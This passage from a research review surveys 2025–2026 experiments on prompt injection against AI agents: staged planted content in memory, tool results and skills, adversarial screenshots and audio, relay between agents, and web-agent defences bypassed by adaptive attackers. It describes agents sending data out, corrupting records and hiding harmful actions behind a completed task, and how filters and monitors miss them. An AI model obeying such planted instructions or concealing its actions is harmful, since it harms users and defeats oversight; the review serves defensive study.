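STAC and AgentLAB tested models from 2025 or earlier. In BLINDSPOT, Asif and colleagues included several newer models and reported separate results for "tool composition", attacks that work mainly by combining actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took a prohibited action in 3% of these attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 in 6%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 7% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 11%. Among the older models, the rates were 28% for GPT-4o and 48% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

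These figures are far below those from AgentLAB, but much of the difference comes from the tests. GPT-4o's rate was 94.1% on AgentLAB's tool chaining and 28% on BLINDSPOT's tool composition. BLINDSPOT gives the agent explicit policies on what it may do, which makes a prohibited step easier to recognise. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol within BLINDSPOT is better evidence of progress than any comparison between the two benchmarks.

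Tool composition was still the most successful of five groups of attacks against every model, but only by a small margin. It succeeded 28% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 18% to 24% for the other groups, and 3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 1% or 2%. So BLINDSPOT doesn't reproduce the wide gap AgentLAB found between tool chaining and most other attacks. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

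They also tested directly whether the lasting effects of actions, as in the file-archive case, change the rate of prohibited actions. In a text-only version of the benchmark, earlier actions didn't change the simulated environment. Across all attacks, GPT-4o's rate of prohibited actions was 15% in the text-only version and 22% in the full one. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 30% to 41%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 1% to 2%.

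An agent that rarely fails in a single run can still fail over many runs. When Asif and colleagues ran each combination of scenario and attack ten times, GPT-5.6 Sol failed at least once in 11% of the combinations and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. An agent can also lower its failure rate by refusing too many requests. On harmless tasks matched to the attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 95% and Claude Opus 4.6 finished 74%, so Sol's resistance to attacks interfered less with legitimate work.

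Results were less favourable in a related benchmark, *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated office worker asks an agent for harmless file edits and later for a risky change. Across nine models, the agent made the risky change in 44.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest rate (92.9%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest (20.5%). Because the late request is risky by itself, these cases test whether earlier cooperation weakens an agent's caution, not whether the agent can recognise harm in a combination of harmless steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant model here but among the weakest in BLINDSPOT, which is a reason not to rank models by any one of these tests.

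Most of the chains in these experiments are also short for current agents. *AgentDoG2* (2026) reports that earlier collections of agent runs for safety testing averaged between 1.5 and 7 tool calls per run, while its own averages 49. Its collection tests whether monitors can recognise unsafe runs, so it does not measure how often attacks on agents succeed at that length. For comparison, *AgentDoG2* uses GPT-6.1 Sol, which is a generation later than any OpenAI model in BLINDSPOT.

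## Experiments with planted content that acts several steps later

In the experiments on tool chains, the attacker was usually the user and could steer the agent with new messages. Liu and colleagues tested a more restricted attacker, who plants content before a run and can't react to anything the agent does. They tested this attacker against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in their ordinary software, but simulated tools handled payments, emails and other outside actions.

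### Staged attacks on Claude Code and Codex

The tasks covered eight kinds of work: shop orders, mail and calendars, code review, office documents, a support knowledge base, system security, company finances, and project records. A typical task asked the agent to compare several sources and report what it found. The attacks pursued seven goals:

- Data exposure: the agent sends protected data to an outsider.
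- Unapproved external action: the agent does something outside the system that the task forbids.
- Parameter tampering: the agent takes a permitted action with a recipient, amount or other detail that the attacker influenced.
- Workflow redirection: the agent directs the work or its result to a person or item that the attacker chose.
- Access change: the agent grants or alters access rights without authority.
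- Persistent context manipulation: the agent stores the attacker's content where later runs may use it.
- Integrity disruption: the agent hides, invents or corrupts a result or record.

Each attack used only one of the six injection surfaces, such as memory or tool results, so the researchers could attribute any effect to that surface.

For each agent, Liu and colleagues recorded 320 clean runs in which it completed its task. They then restored the starting state, planted the content and ran the same task again. Language models had written the planted content in advance. This content was the only deliberate difference between the two runs, and the agent chose all its own actions in both. After a final human review, 479 attacked runs remained, 240 on Claude Code and 239 on Codex, each paired with its clean run.

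Of these attacks, 62 (12.9%) took two steps, 237 (49.5%) took three and 180 (37.6%) took four or more. These counts exclude the agent's ordinary work, and full runs averaged about 25 tool calls. The attacks' influence passed through reports, workspace files, memory and work that the agent delegated to sub-agents.

The user still got the complete deliverable in 387 of the 479 runs (80.8%). In the other 92, the agent kept to the main task but altered the deliverable or cut it short. Liu and colleagues had excluded runs in which the agent abandoned the task, since a user would notice that. The 80.8% therefore covers only attacks that left the main task running, and doesn't show how often attacks in general would escape notice.

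### Why the 479 attacks give no success rate

Liu and colleagues kept only attacks that worked. Their records of the earlier stages include failures, but those don't yield a usable rate either.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of task, goal and surface tried | 837 | 1,016 |
| Attacked runs carried out | 834 | 1,236 |
| Combinations with a successful run | 505 | 765 |
| Attacks selected for final review | 256 | 256 |
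| Attacks kept | 240 | 239 |

Attacks succeeded in 61% of the runs on Claude Code and 62% of those on Codex. Dividing the same successes by all combinations gives 60% and 75%, which makes Codex look easier to attack because the researchers allowed more attempts per combination on it. The per-run rates also depend on the choices of the researchers, who skipped combinations that had already worked on a task. A language model judged whether attacks succeeded, and when people reviewed the 512 selected attacks, they found that 29 had not.

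The collection is better evidence of how widely such attacks can work. For each agent, the model rated at least one attack as successful on each of the 320 tasks. The confirmed attacks on each agent cover all eight kinds of work, all seven goals and all six surfaces, so securing only tool results or only memory would leave the agent open to attack through other surfaces. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the same planted content would succeed again, or on a task it wasn't written for.

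*ROPE* (2026) reports success rates over all cases for a related attack. It used AgentLAB's task-injection cases, which spread a harmful goal over an inbox, a calendar and files. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 71.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% on Qwen3-235B and 28.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are older models in a different test environment, so the figures can't replace the missing rates on Claude Code and Codex.

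### When the agent meets the content

An attacker who controls one document can't always tell when, or whether, an agent will open it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* measured how the timing affects an attack's success. It used 20 scenarios, each with a task the agent could complete in three tool calls, and put an instruction in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call. An attack succeeded if the agent then used a tool with the attacker's address, file or other target. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 trials at each position.

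| Tool result with the instruction | Trials in which the agent reached it | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate is the chance that the agent reaches the instruction multiplied by the chance that it then follows it, which gives 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 for the first result and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 for the second. Most of the drop occurs because the agent reaches the instruction less often. Many tasks needed fewer calls than the scenario provided, and the agent had often answered the user before making a second call. The three-tool tasks have no fourth or fifth position, so the zero success rates there are little evidence of resistance.

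Agents that reached the instruction also followed it less often at later positions: 12 of 18 times in the first result, 4 of 7 in the second and 2 of 7 in the third. The study suggests that an agent well into a task may be harder to divert, but with only seven such trials at each later position, the decline could also be chance. Between neighbouring positions, only the fall in the overall success rate from the first to the second was statistically significant.

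Of the 18 successful attacks, 12 (67%) entered through the first tool result, and the study recommends filtering at least that result. This share depends heavily on how short the tasks were. In the four file scenarios, the agent usually had to search for a document and then open it. The attack succeeded three times through the second result and twice through the first, so the study recommends filtering both in such tasks. An agent that makes 25 calls would have many more results to check.

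Limiting the agent to three, five or seven turns made almost no difference. At the first position, the success rate was 60% with three or five turns and 65% with seven, a difference of one trial. It was 20% at the second position and 10% at the third under every limit. The agent usually finished within three calls, so a higher limit rarely gave it more to read, and the result doesn't extend to tasks that need dozens of calls.

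Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted instructions in 100 trials. In 9 of the 20 trials at the first position, however, it called no tool and so never received the planted content. The other 11 are better evidence of resistance, because it called tools and still didn't do what the attacker wanted, but the sample is small.

An agent that does not follow an injected instruction may not have recognised it as an attack. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents ignored most failed injections and seldom rejected them explicitly. The study put the same instruction in different places that agents normally read during longer tasks. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's documentation as when it was in a code or data file. So even when an agent reads an instruction, its source can affect whether the agent follows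 it.

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the timing effect on longer tasks. Their benchmark has 87 tasks averaging about 16 steps. They kept the type of attack constant and varied when the agent first encountered the planted content. Attacks again succeeded more often when the agent encountered it earlier, so the effect isn't confined to three-call tasks.

These findings are compatible with the staged attacks, in which harm often came three or more steps after the agent took in the content, because the two kinds of study measure different intervals. The depth study varied how much of the task came before the planted content, while Liu and colleagues counted the steps between the content and the harm. Content in the first tool result can still take many steps to cause damage. The depth study also used a direct instruction, whereas Liu and colleagues used content fitted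 to the task, such as the false refund record. They don't report success by position, so we can't tell from their collection whether early content succeeds more often in staged attacks.

### Where an attack stops

A success rate shows whether an attack reached its goal, but a failed attack may have stopped at any of several points. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique random code in each piece of planted content and logged where the code turned up. In the two-agent version of the test, the first agent reads a web page and writes a summary to shared memory. The second agent reads the summary and sends a report. The log distinguishes four stages:

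1. Exposed: the code is in something that a tool returned.
2. Persisted: the first agent has written the code to memory.
3. Relayed: the second agent has read the code from memory.
4. Executed: the code is in an outgoing report.

Wang ran this test and three others that involved a single agent. In all of them, the task was to summarise a document and email the result. For runs without a defence, the table gives successful attacks out of all attacked runs.

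| How the content reached the agent | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in memory | 12/12 | 0/24 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| In a tool result | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Web page, then shared memory | 8/8 | 8/8 | 3/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Request to raise its privileges first | 0/28 | 1/28 | 1/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

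Every agent in these tests read the planted content, so the failures can't be due to agents finishing before they reached it, as many failures in the depth study were. Wang reports 764 attacked runs, but 256 of those were clean controls, so 508 were actually attacked.

In the two-agent test, whether the code was sent out depended entirely on the first agent's summary. The code entered memory in 19 runs, and the second agent sent it out in all 19. The two Claude models never wrote it to memory in 40 runs. Wang concludes that developers should pay particular attention to which model writes to shared memory, since a summary that leaves out the attack protects every agent that reads it.

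However, the random code only tracks a piece of text, and an attack can still have influence after the code is lost. A summary might restate a false claim in new words and drop the code, and the log would then wrongly show that the attack had stopped. This may matter less for Wang's attacks, which were plain instructions. In a case like the refund attack, it could hide the step that leads to harm.

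DeepSeek Chat never followed instructions already in its memory but always followed those in tool results. Wang tentatively suggests that it treats stored records as less reliable than live results. That doesn't fit the two-agent test well, because the second DeepSeek agent also read the instruction from memory and followed it all eight times. The first agent's rewriting may have made the instruction look more legitimate. A test of memory alone would have made DeepSeek look safe.

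The delay before the harmful action also varied. GPT-4o-mini usually acted on the next step and never took more than two. DeepSeek mostly took two or three steps, but in some runs it finished the legitimate task first and acted up to 12 steps after reading the content. A monitor that watches only the next few actions would miss those runs. The privilege attacks succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs, but Wang attributes this to an openly hostile request, so the result is weaker evidence about chains.

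### Relay between agents

Wang also paired different models, using a PDF document as the source. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summary, the code never reached memory, so GPT-4o-mini had nothing harmful to act on. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku read it, the attack succeeded in two of three runs. Wang suggests that Claude removes an attack when it writes to memory but doesn't resist one inherited from another agent.

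With only three runs per pair, the 95% confidence interval for that result is 21% to 94%. In the larger single-agent test, Claude Haiku read planted instructions from memory 20 times and never followed them, which also counts against the explanation. Another possible cause is the scoring, which counts any outgoing report containing the code as a successful attack, even if the agent quoted the instruction to warn about it. Wang checked 22 successful runs by hand and found no such error, but those came from the earlier text tests.

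In the same tests, a simple defence, a keyword filter on what agents write to memory, blocked all 12 attacks in the PDF tests but none in the two-agent web-page test with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. Wang says that when this and other defences failed, it was because they guarded a different channel from the one under attack. That explanation is incomplete, because the attack in the web-page test did pass through an agent's write to memory, which the filter was meant to check.

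Relay also occurs with other models and through channels other than shared memory. In the six-agent system of *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, injections also spread through messages. One form of harm was a task sent to the wrong agent, such as compliance work going to a coding agent that lacks the relevant safeguards. Attacks can also spread between agents that have no direct connection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies this in independent assistants whose users ask them to read and write shared material. Each assistant does an authorised task, and the material carries the attack to the next one.

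### What matched runs add

An attacked run mixes harmful actions with ordinary ones, and a verdict on the whole run can't separate them. The matched clean run helps by showing what the agent did on the same task without the planted content. Liu and colleagues used these pairs of runs to label every boundary action, meaning a fully specified message or tool call that is about to have an external, lasting or deliverable effect. They labelled an action as part of the attack if it advanced the attacker's goal and, without the planted content, the agent wouldn't have proposed its effect or would have proposed it differently.

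The attacked runs contained 1,611 boundary actions, of which 1,140 advanced the attack and 471 were ordinary work. Each run had an average of 2.4 harmful actions, so there was often more than one chance to intervene. Stopping every action in a compromised run would block a good deal of legitimate work. Liu and colleagues later used these labels of harmful and ordinary actions to test auditors that review actions before execution.

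Agents can vary from run to run anyway, so a difference between two runs doesn't prove that the planted content caused it. Liu and colleagues also required evidence in the record that linked the action to the content. The labels still depend on judgement, since models proposed them and the researchers reviewed them. No separate group of annotators checked how far people would agree.

Clean runs can also help show whether an attack gives early warning. Wang measured how far the wording of each tool call departed from the user's request, on a scale where 0 means very similar. When GPT-4o-mini was attacked through memory, the clean and attacked runs scored 0.56 and 0.57 at the first step, and 0.71 and 0.75 at the second, when the agent sent the legitimate report. The score rose clearly above these levels only at the third step, reaching 0.87 when the agent sent the harmful message, which was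 too late to serve as a warning.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, examined how much a single attacked run can establish. They replayed runs exactly up to the point where the agent read the planted instruction, then let the agent continue several times from there. Let *p* be the chance that the agent follows the instruction from a given starting point, and *m* the average of *p* over all starting points. The share of the variation in outcomes already fixed when the agent reads the instruction is

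*V* = Var(*p*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)].

*V* is 1 if the starting point fully determines the outcome, and 0 if every starting point has the same chance of success. In the second case, the outcome depends entirely on what the agent generates afterwards.

For the small model Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 when it answered directly and 0.62 when it reasoned first. On the banking tasks, the first half of the reasoning resolved about 55% of the remaining uncertainty. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

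This limits what one matched pair can show about agents that reason. The pair can show which action the planted content caused in that run, but the same content might fail on the next try, and an attack that failed once might succeed. Across the models and tasks that Jia and colleagues tested, two runs from the same starting point disagreed 1% to 10% of the time without reasoning and 6% to 35% with it. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on three of the four task sets, they estimate that it takes 3 to 11 runs per task for the majority outcome to be right 90% of the time.

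## Experiments with images, screenshots and sound

Most of the experiments so far used planted text, which a filter can at least inspect. Many agents also work from screenshots, photographs and recordings, and an attacker can use these to steer an agent too.

### How images and sound reach the model

A language model processes tokens, so software has to convert an image or recording before the model can use it. Some systems transcribe it with text or speech recognition and give the model the text. Others use an encoder, which turns the image or sound into lists of numbers that enter the model alongside those representing words. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of doing this with sound. Some models divide a recording into audio tokens and add those to their vocabulary,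 some translate its acoustic features into the numerical form they use for text, and some do both. In every case, the model receives the recording and the user's words as one input, and it may treat speech in the recording as something to analyse or as a request to carry out.

An encoder produces no text for a filter to check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a user who uploads a photo of a forbidden request and asks only for help with the assignment in the photo. The filter approves the typed message, but the model reads the forbidden request in the photo. Transcription produces text that a filter could check, but *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) warns that text-recognition and vision components may pass untrusted content to the model without enforcing any record of its source.

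Researchers have tested three designs:

- The image carries the whole instruction.
- Text and image work together, and the attack is much weaker without either of them.
- The image changes what the model writes, and the agent's software then turns that output into an action.

The designs overlap, because any image that leads to an action does so through the model's output. But only some experiments measure how often an attack changes the output without causing the intended action.

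### Images that carry the whole instruction

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate phones from screenshots. The researchers took 96 screenshots from ten popular apps and made 1,111 altered versions. These contained text that another user could have posted, such as a review or comment, meant to draw the agent toward the wrong action. Each of five models received an altered screenshot and a harmless user request, then chose one action. The attack succeeded if the model chose the action the attacker wanted. Success rates ranged from 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

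Attack success depended far more on the attacker's goal than on the model. Success rates varied by about 82 percentage points across the eleven goals, 23 across apps and 7 across models. The rates were highest, up to 88%, for goals such as making the agent wait, scroll or open a link. Attempts to make it follow an account or enable a permission worked about 17% to 26% of the time. The overall rates therefore combine nuisances with more serious risks.

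Some of the results counted as successes may also be ordinary mistakes. Guo and colleagues didn't run the same requests on unaltered screenshots, so they can't tell how often an agent would have chosen the wrong item without the alteration. Each test ends after one action, so it shows whether an image can start a chain but not whether the agent would continue it.

Rejecting screenshots that look altered seems to be an unreliable defence. In a sample of 200, how realistic an altered screenshot looked had almost no relation to whether the attack worked (a correlation of −0.03). When Guo and colleagues used a small vision model to check whether screenshots were genuine, it flagged 58.7% of the altered ones but also 36.5% of the clean ones. Because a phone agent takes a new screenshot at every step, a harmless ten-step task would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were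 independent (1 − 0.635¹⁰).

### Text and images that work together

The altered skills in *MMSkillRisk* also contain the malicious instruction in an image, but the accompanying text matters a great deal. The benchmark's 108 cases use 36 altered skills and run on nine combinations of model and agent software. Attacks succeeded more often through images than through plain text in every combination. The table gives all figures in per cent. The last two columns cover the seven combinations for which the study traced the agent's progress from opening the image to acting on it.

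| Software and model | Success, instruction in text | Success, instruction in image | Image attack and user's task both succeeded | Agent recognised the instruction in the image | Agent acted, once it had recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3 | 81.5 | 72.2 | – | – |
| Codex, Kimi K2.6 | 32.4 | 65.7 | 49.1 | 70.4 | 93 |
| Codex, Kimi K3 | 14.8 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 96.3 | 39 |
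| Codex, Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 13.0 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 94.4 | 34 |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2.6 | 36.1 | 50.9 | 35.2 | 53.7 | 95 |
| Claude Code, Kimi K3 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 99.1 | 18 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 21.3 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 100.0 | 28 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 8.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6 | 62.0 | 49.1 | 75.9 | 82 |
| All | 26.7 | 43.1 | 36.5 | 84.3 | 50 |

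Agents opened the image in 99.9% of cases because the task required it. Kimi K3 almost always recognised the instruction and usually did not follow it. Kimi K2.6 missed the instruction much more often, but nearly always followed it when it recognised it. The study suggests that agents which missed the instruction took it for part of the illustration. Recognition is harder to establish than action, because an agent that understood the instruction but silently ignored it might leave the same record as one that never noticed it.

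The range from 12.0% to 81.5% reflects the software as well as the model. Three models ran with both Codex and Claude Code, and all three had rates 5 to 20 percentage points higher with Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate here, ran only with Codex. It was the model most resistant to combined tool calls in the tests by Asif and colleagues, so a model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to the other.

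In 36.5% of cases, or about 85% of the successful attacks, the agent carried out the attacker's operation and also finished the user's task. A user who checked only the result would therefore seldom have seen a problem. In the five combinations also tested with clean skills, the altered skills lowered task completion by at most 3.6 points.

These rates measure how often agents attempted harmful operations, including those that a permission check then blocked. The researchers had also switched off the products' usual approval prompts, which might have let a careful user stop some of the attacks.

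A further test with Kimi K3 tried the altered text and the altered images separately. With the altered text but clean images, the success rate was zero. With the altered images but the original text, it fell from 38.0% to 7.4% in Codex and from 17.6% to 1.9% in Claude Code. Both image-only rates are lower than those for the same instruction written out as text (14.8% and 13.0%). Agents followed the images because the altered text instructed them to use the images as part of the procedure, so the higher overall rate for images doesn't mean that agents trust images more than text.

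Existing scanners would have been little help to someone checking skills before installation. Each of five public scanners flagged between one and four of the 36 altered skills, and the same number of the 28 clean ones. Most alerts concerned content that was already in the clean version. The scanners mainly examine text, code and metadata, so they could easily miss an instruction in an image.

#### The same instruction in two forms

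Phone agents often receive each screen twice, as a picture and as a text description of its buttons and labels. *MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that put the same instruction in the picture, in the description or in both. It combined nine ordinary phone tasks with twelve attack goals, for 108 cases, and let agents take up to 20 actions on an emulated Android phone. Attacks worked better when the instruction appeared in both forms.

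Repetition alone might make an instruction more persuasive, so the researchers added controls in which the agent saw the instruction the same number of times. They conclude that agreement between image and text has an effect beyond repetition. An agent may treat the image and the text as independent confirmation of each other, although both show the same screen and the same attacker wrote their content. The 108 cases reuse the same tasks and goals, so they amount to fewer than 108 independent tests.

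#### An early joint attack

In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) introduced CrossInject, an attack that combines an altered image, text added to the user's command and a plain instruction placed in a document or web page that the agent consults. They tested it on two agents, one that writes recipes from photos of ingredients and one that writes poems about landscapes, each with two models. They tried to make the agents do an unrelated language task, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

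For that task, with the instruction in a document, CrossInject succeeded 84% to 97% of the time. The plain instruction alone succeeded 25% to 76% of the time, so it accounted for much of the attack's success. Leaving out the change to the image lowered the full attack's success by 6 to 28 points, and leaving out the added text lowered it by 6 to 47 points. An earlier method that altered only the image never succeeded. CrossInject was less successful at getting the agents to edit text, succeeding 25% to 66% of the time through documents and 8% to 64% through web pages.

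Two simple defences, reminding the agent of its role and blurring the image, had little effect on the sentiment task. Attacks still succeeded 71% to 86% of the time, even when the defences were combined.

CrossInject is weaker evidence about planted content than these rates suggest. The attacker could change the user's own command, which someone who controls only a web page can't do. The main tests also ended in a written answer instead of a tool call. In a small trial that did end in a physical action, a toy vehicle instructed to obey traffic rules drove on at a stop sign in 4 of 10 runs when the user's command told it to, and in 9 of 10 when the researchers also altered the sign and added text to the command.

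### From a screenshot to a terminal command

A harmful command written by a model can do harm only if the agent's software recognises the command and runs it. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how many attacks succeeded at each of these steps. In its tests, a user asks an agent to do a harmless job on a computer, and the agent visits a web page during the job. The page contains an image with no readable instruction, which the attacker has optimised to make one particular model produce a chosen terminal command.

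The researchers combined 15 attack goals, two web pages and four harmless tasks, and ran all 120 combinations on each of five small open models, for 600 cases. They report three rates:

- Text success (84.5%): the model's output contained the complete command.
- Action success (47.0%): the agent's software recognised the output as the intended action.
- End-to-end success (20.3%): the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a private key copied or a service stopped.

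Assuming that every case that passed one step had also passed all earlier steps, 55.6% of the commands became recognised actions, and 43.3% of those actions caused the intended harm. The end-to-end rate is then the product of the three shares, 0.845 × 0.556 × 0.433 = 0.203. The table gives the counts for each model, with the share that passed each step in brackets.

| Model | Cases | Command in output | Recognised as action | Intended harm |
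|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 120 | 107 | 80 (75%) | 67 (84%) |
| Aguvis-7B | 120 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 30 (50%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 120 | 85 | 52 (61%) | 17 (33%) |
| EvoCUA-8B | 120 | 95 | 60 (63%) | 8 (13%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 | 120 | 30 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 600 | 507 | 282 (56%) | 122 (43%) |

The definitions imply this nesting, but Liu and colleagues don't state it. In places they describe text success as an offline measurement, made before the image went onto a live page. If so, part of the first loss would come from how a browser displays the image, not from the agent's software.

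UI-TARS shows why the steps need to be measured separately. It produced the attacker's command every time but never caused the intended harm, so it would look like the most dangerous of the five by text success alone and the safest by harm alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of harm to wrong clicks and repeated actions, which means the model wasn't resisting the attack. A more capable agent might make fewer such errors and complete more of the attack.

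In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the protected file and then returned to the software installation that the user had asked for, so again, completing the user's task did not show that the agent had behaved safely. All four harmless tasks involved opening a terminal anyway, which may have made the attack easier to fit in than it would be in a shopping task, for example.

The attacks were also fragile. The attacker had to train each image on the target model. In a control test, the image worked in 11 of 12 trials at the position it was trained for and in none of 96 trials elsewhere on the page. The results show that an image can make open agents with small models do damage, but they don't measure how often this would work on commercial agents, whose models an attacker can't train on directly.

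### Sound and video

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that a recording can lead to tool calls. Their attacker alters a recording that the user gives to an assistant, such as a meeting to transcribe, but can't hear or change the user's request. The altered recording makes the model write the attacker's instruction into its response, and the model then treats that instruction as the user's. Across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on requests the attacker hadn't seen.

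Those rates cover everything from refusing to answer to misusing tools, so they don't measure harmful tool calls alone. But Chen and colleagues showed that altered recordings could make commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft run sensitive searches, download malicious files and email the user's information to an attacker. Some of these attacks needed several tool calls in a row, so they were chained injections that began with audio. The attacker needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one, but many developers publish their models' weights. Chen and colleagues reported the flaws to both companies.

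*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested sound that plays while the user is speaking. It reports cases in which the user couldn't hear the injected instruction and the agent bypassed security procedures or damaged data.

An attack can also pass through a separate speech-recognition model. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the attacker has already tampered with that model so that it inserts an instruction into the transcript whenever a particular person speaks. An ordinary agent then receives the transcript as the user's message. The attack could get all four tested agents, one running GPT-4o and three running Claude models, to make a harmful bank transfer. The agent has little basis for rejecting the instruction, because it appears to come from the user. However, the attacker must control the speech model, so an outsider who can only plant a recording can't use this attack.

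No published test of video injection seems to end in a tool call. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) includes video injections but evaluates the model's answers, not its tool calls. In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) infer a risk from the results with images, since software can split a video into frames. This inference is reasonable, but it gives no estimate of how often such an attack would work on an agent.

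### Web-agent defences against an adaptive attacker

The scanners in MMSkillRisk failed against attackers who hadn't tried to evade them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) lets attackers try to evade the defenses. Its web pages show a pop-up with an ordinary-looking request, such as a notice about signing in. The pop-up's button leads to an attacker's page or starts a download, but the address appears only in the page's code, not in the screenshot.

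The researchers tested two agents, both running the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. One receives only screenshots, and the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. They recorded whether the agent reached the attacker's page (diversion), whether it interacted with that page (engagement), and whether it did what the attacker wanted (compromise) by typing into a false sign-in form, granting a permission or downloading a file. Unlike the rates in *AgentHijack*, these three can't be divided by one another to find the loss at each step, because downloads happen without any visit to the attacker's page and so count only toward compromise. For the undefended agent with the page list, compromise (89.3%) was higher than engagement (84.7%).

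The fixed attack used the same pop-ups against every defence. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defended agent's responses. The table gives compromise rates in per cent for the defences that made the most difference and one typical detector.

| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adaptive | With page list, fixed | With page list, adaptive |
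|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | – | 89.3 | – |
| WARD-2B (detects malicious pages) | 91.5 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard (detects injections in screenshots) | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction (compares each action with the task) | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| In-context defence (gives the agent examples of caution) | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Average of all defences | 78.2 | 91.9 | 81.4 | 92.0 |

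Most of the defences did almost nothing even against the fixed attack, so adapting the attack mainly affected the few that had worked. SnapGuard had looked strong, but nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the page was, regardless of what the pop-up asked for. Several of the same defences reduced success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that stated the malicious task openly, which is much easier to detect than a routine request with a bad destination.

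DeAction worked best for the agent with the page list, especially when the attacker wanted a permission, because it checks whether an action serves the user's task. It also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with that agent, and in 5 of 60 with the agent that used only screenshots. Zhang and colleagues ended each run at the first alarm, but DeAction is designed to give the agent feedback and let it correct itself, so a false alarm might be less disruptive in normal use.

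Training a detector on the attack pages cut compromises to zero for both agents. But the retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1%. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The zero was also measured on fixed pop-ups, and an attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might still succeed.

Attack pages developed against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on other models without changes, compromising agents running Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B an average of 84% to 95% of the time. All three models are fairly small, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial agents would do.

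### When every part is harmless alone

In the strictest form of a cross-modal attack, the text and the image would each be harmless alone. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate audio and video, offers a way to classify such cases by how many of the inputs are harmful on their own. The harm is "full" if all of them are, "diluted" if only some are, and "composed" if none are.

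None of the agent experiments above is clearly a composed case. The altered skills in *MMSkillRisk* are diluted, because the text is harmless but the image spells out the unauthorised operation. When *MobileInject* puts the same malicious instruction in the picture and the description, each contains the full harm. The pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues tested come closest, because what the agent sees looks routine and the danger is in an address elsewhere in the page. But that address leads to an attacker's site, so a check on the destination could in principle catch the attack without examining the pop-up.

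Tests without agents suggest that harm that arises only from combining inputs would be hard to detect. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs images and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together. Vision-language models reliably identified the content of each, but often failed to work out how the two combined to cause harm. Changing the detail that made a pair harmful also had little effect on their verdicts.

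However, a model that can't explain a harmful combination won't necessarily act on one. No published experiment seems to show an agent making a harmful tool call because of an image and a text that are each harmless alone. The file-archive case shows that harmless text requests can combine into harm, but whether splitting them between text and images would make agents more likely to comply is untested.

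## What information-flow theory says about tracking sources

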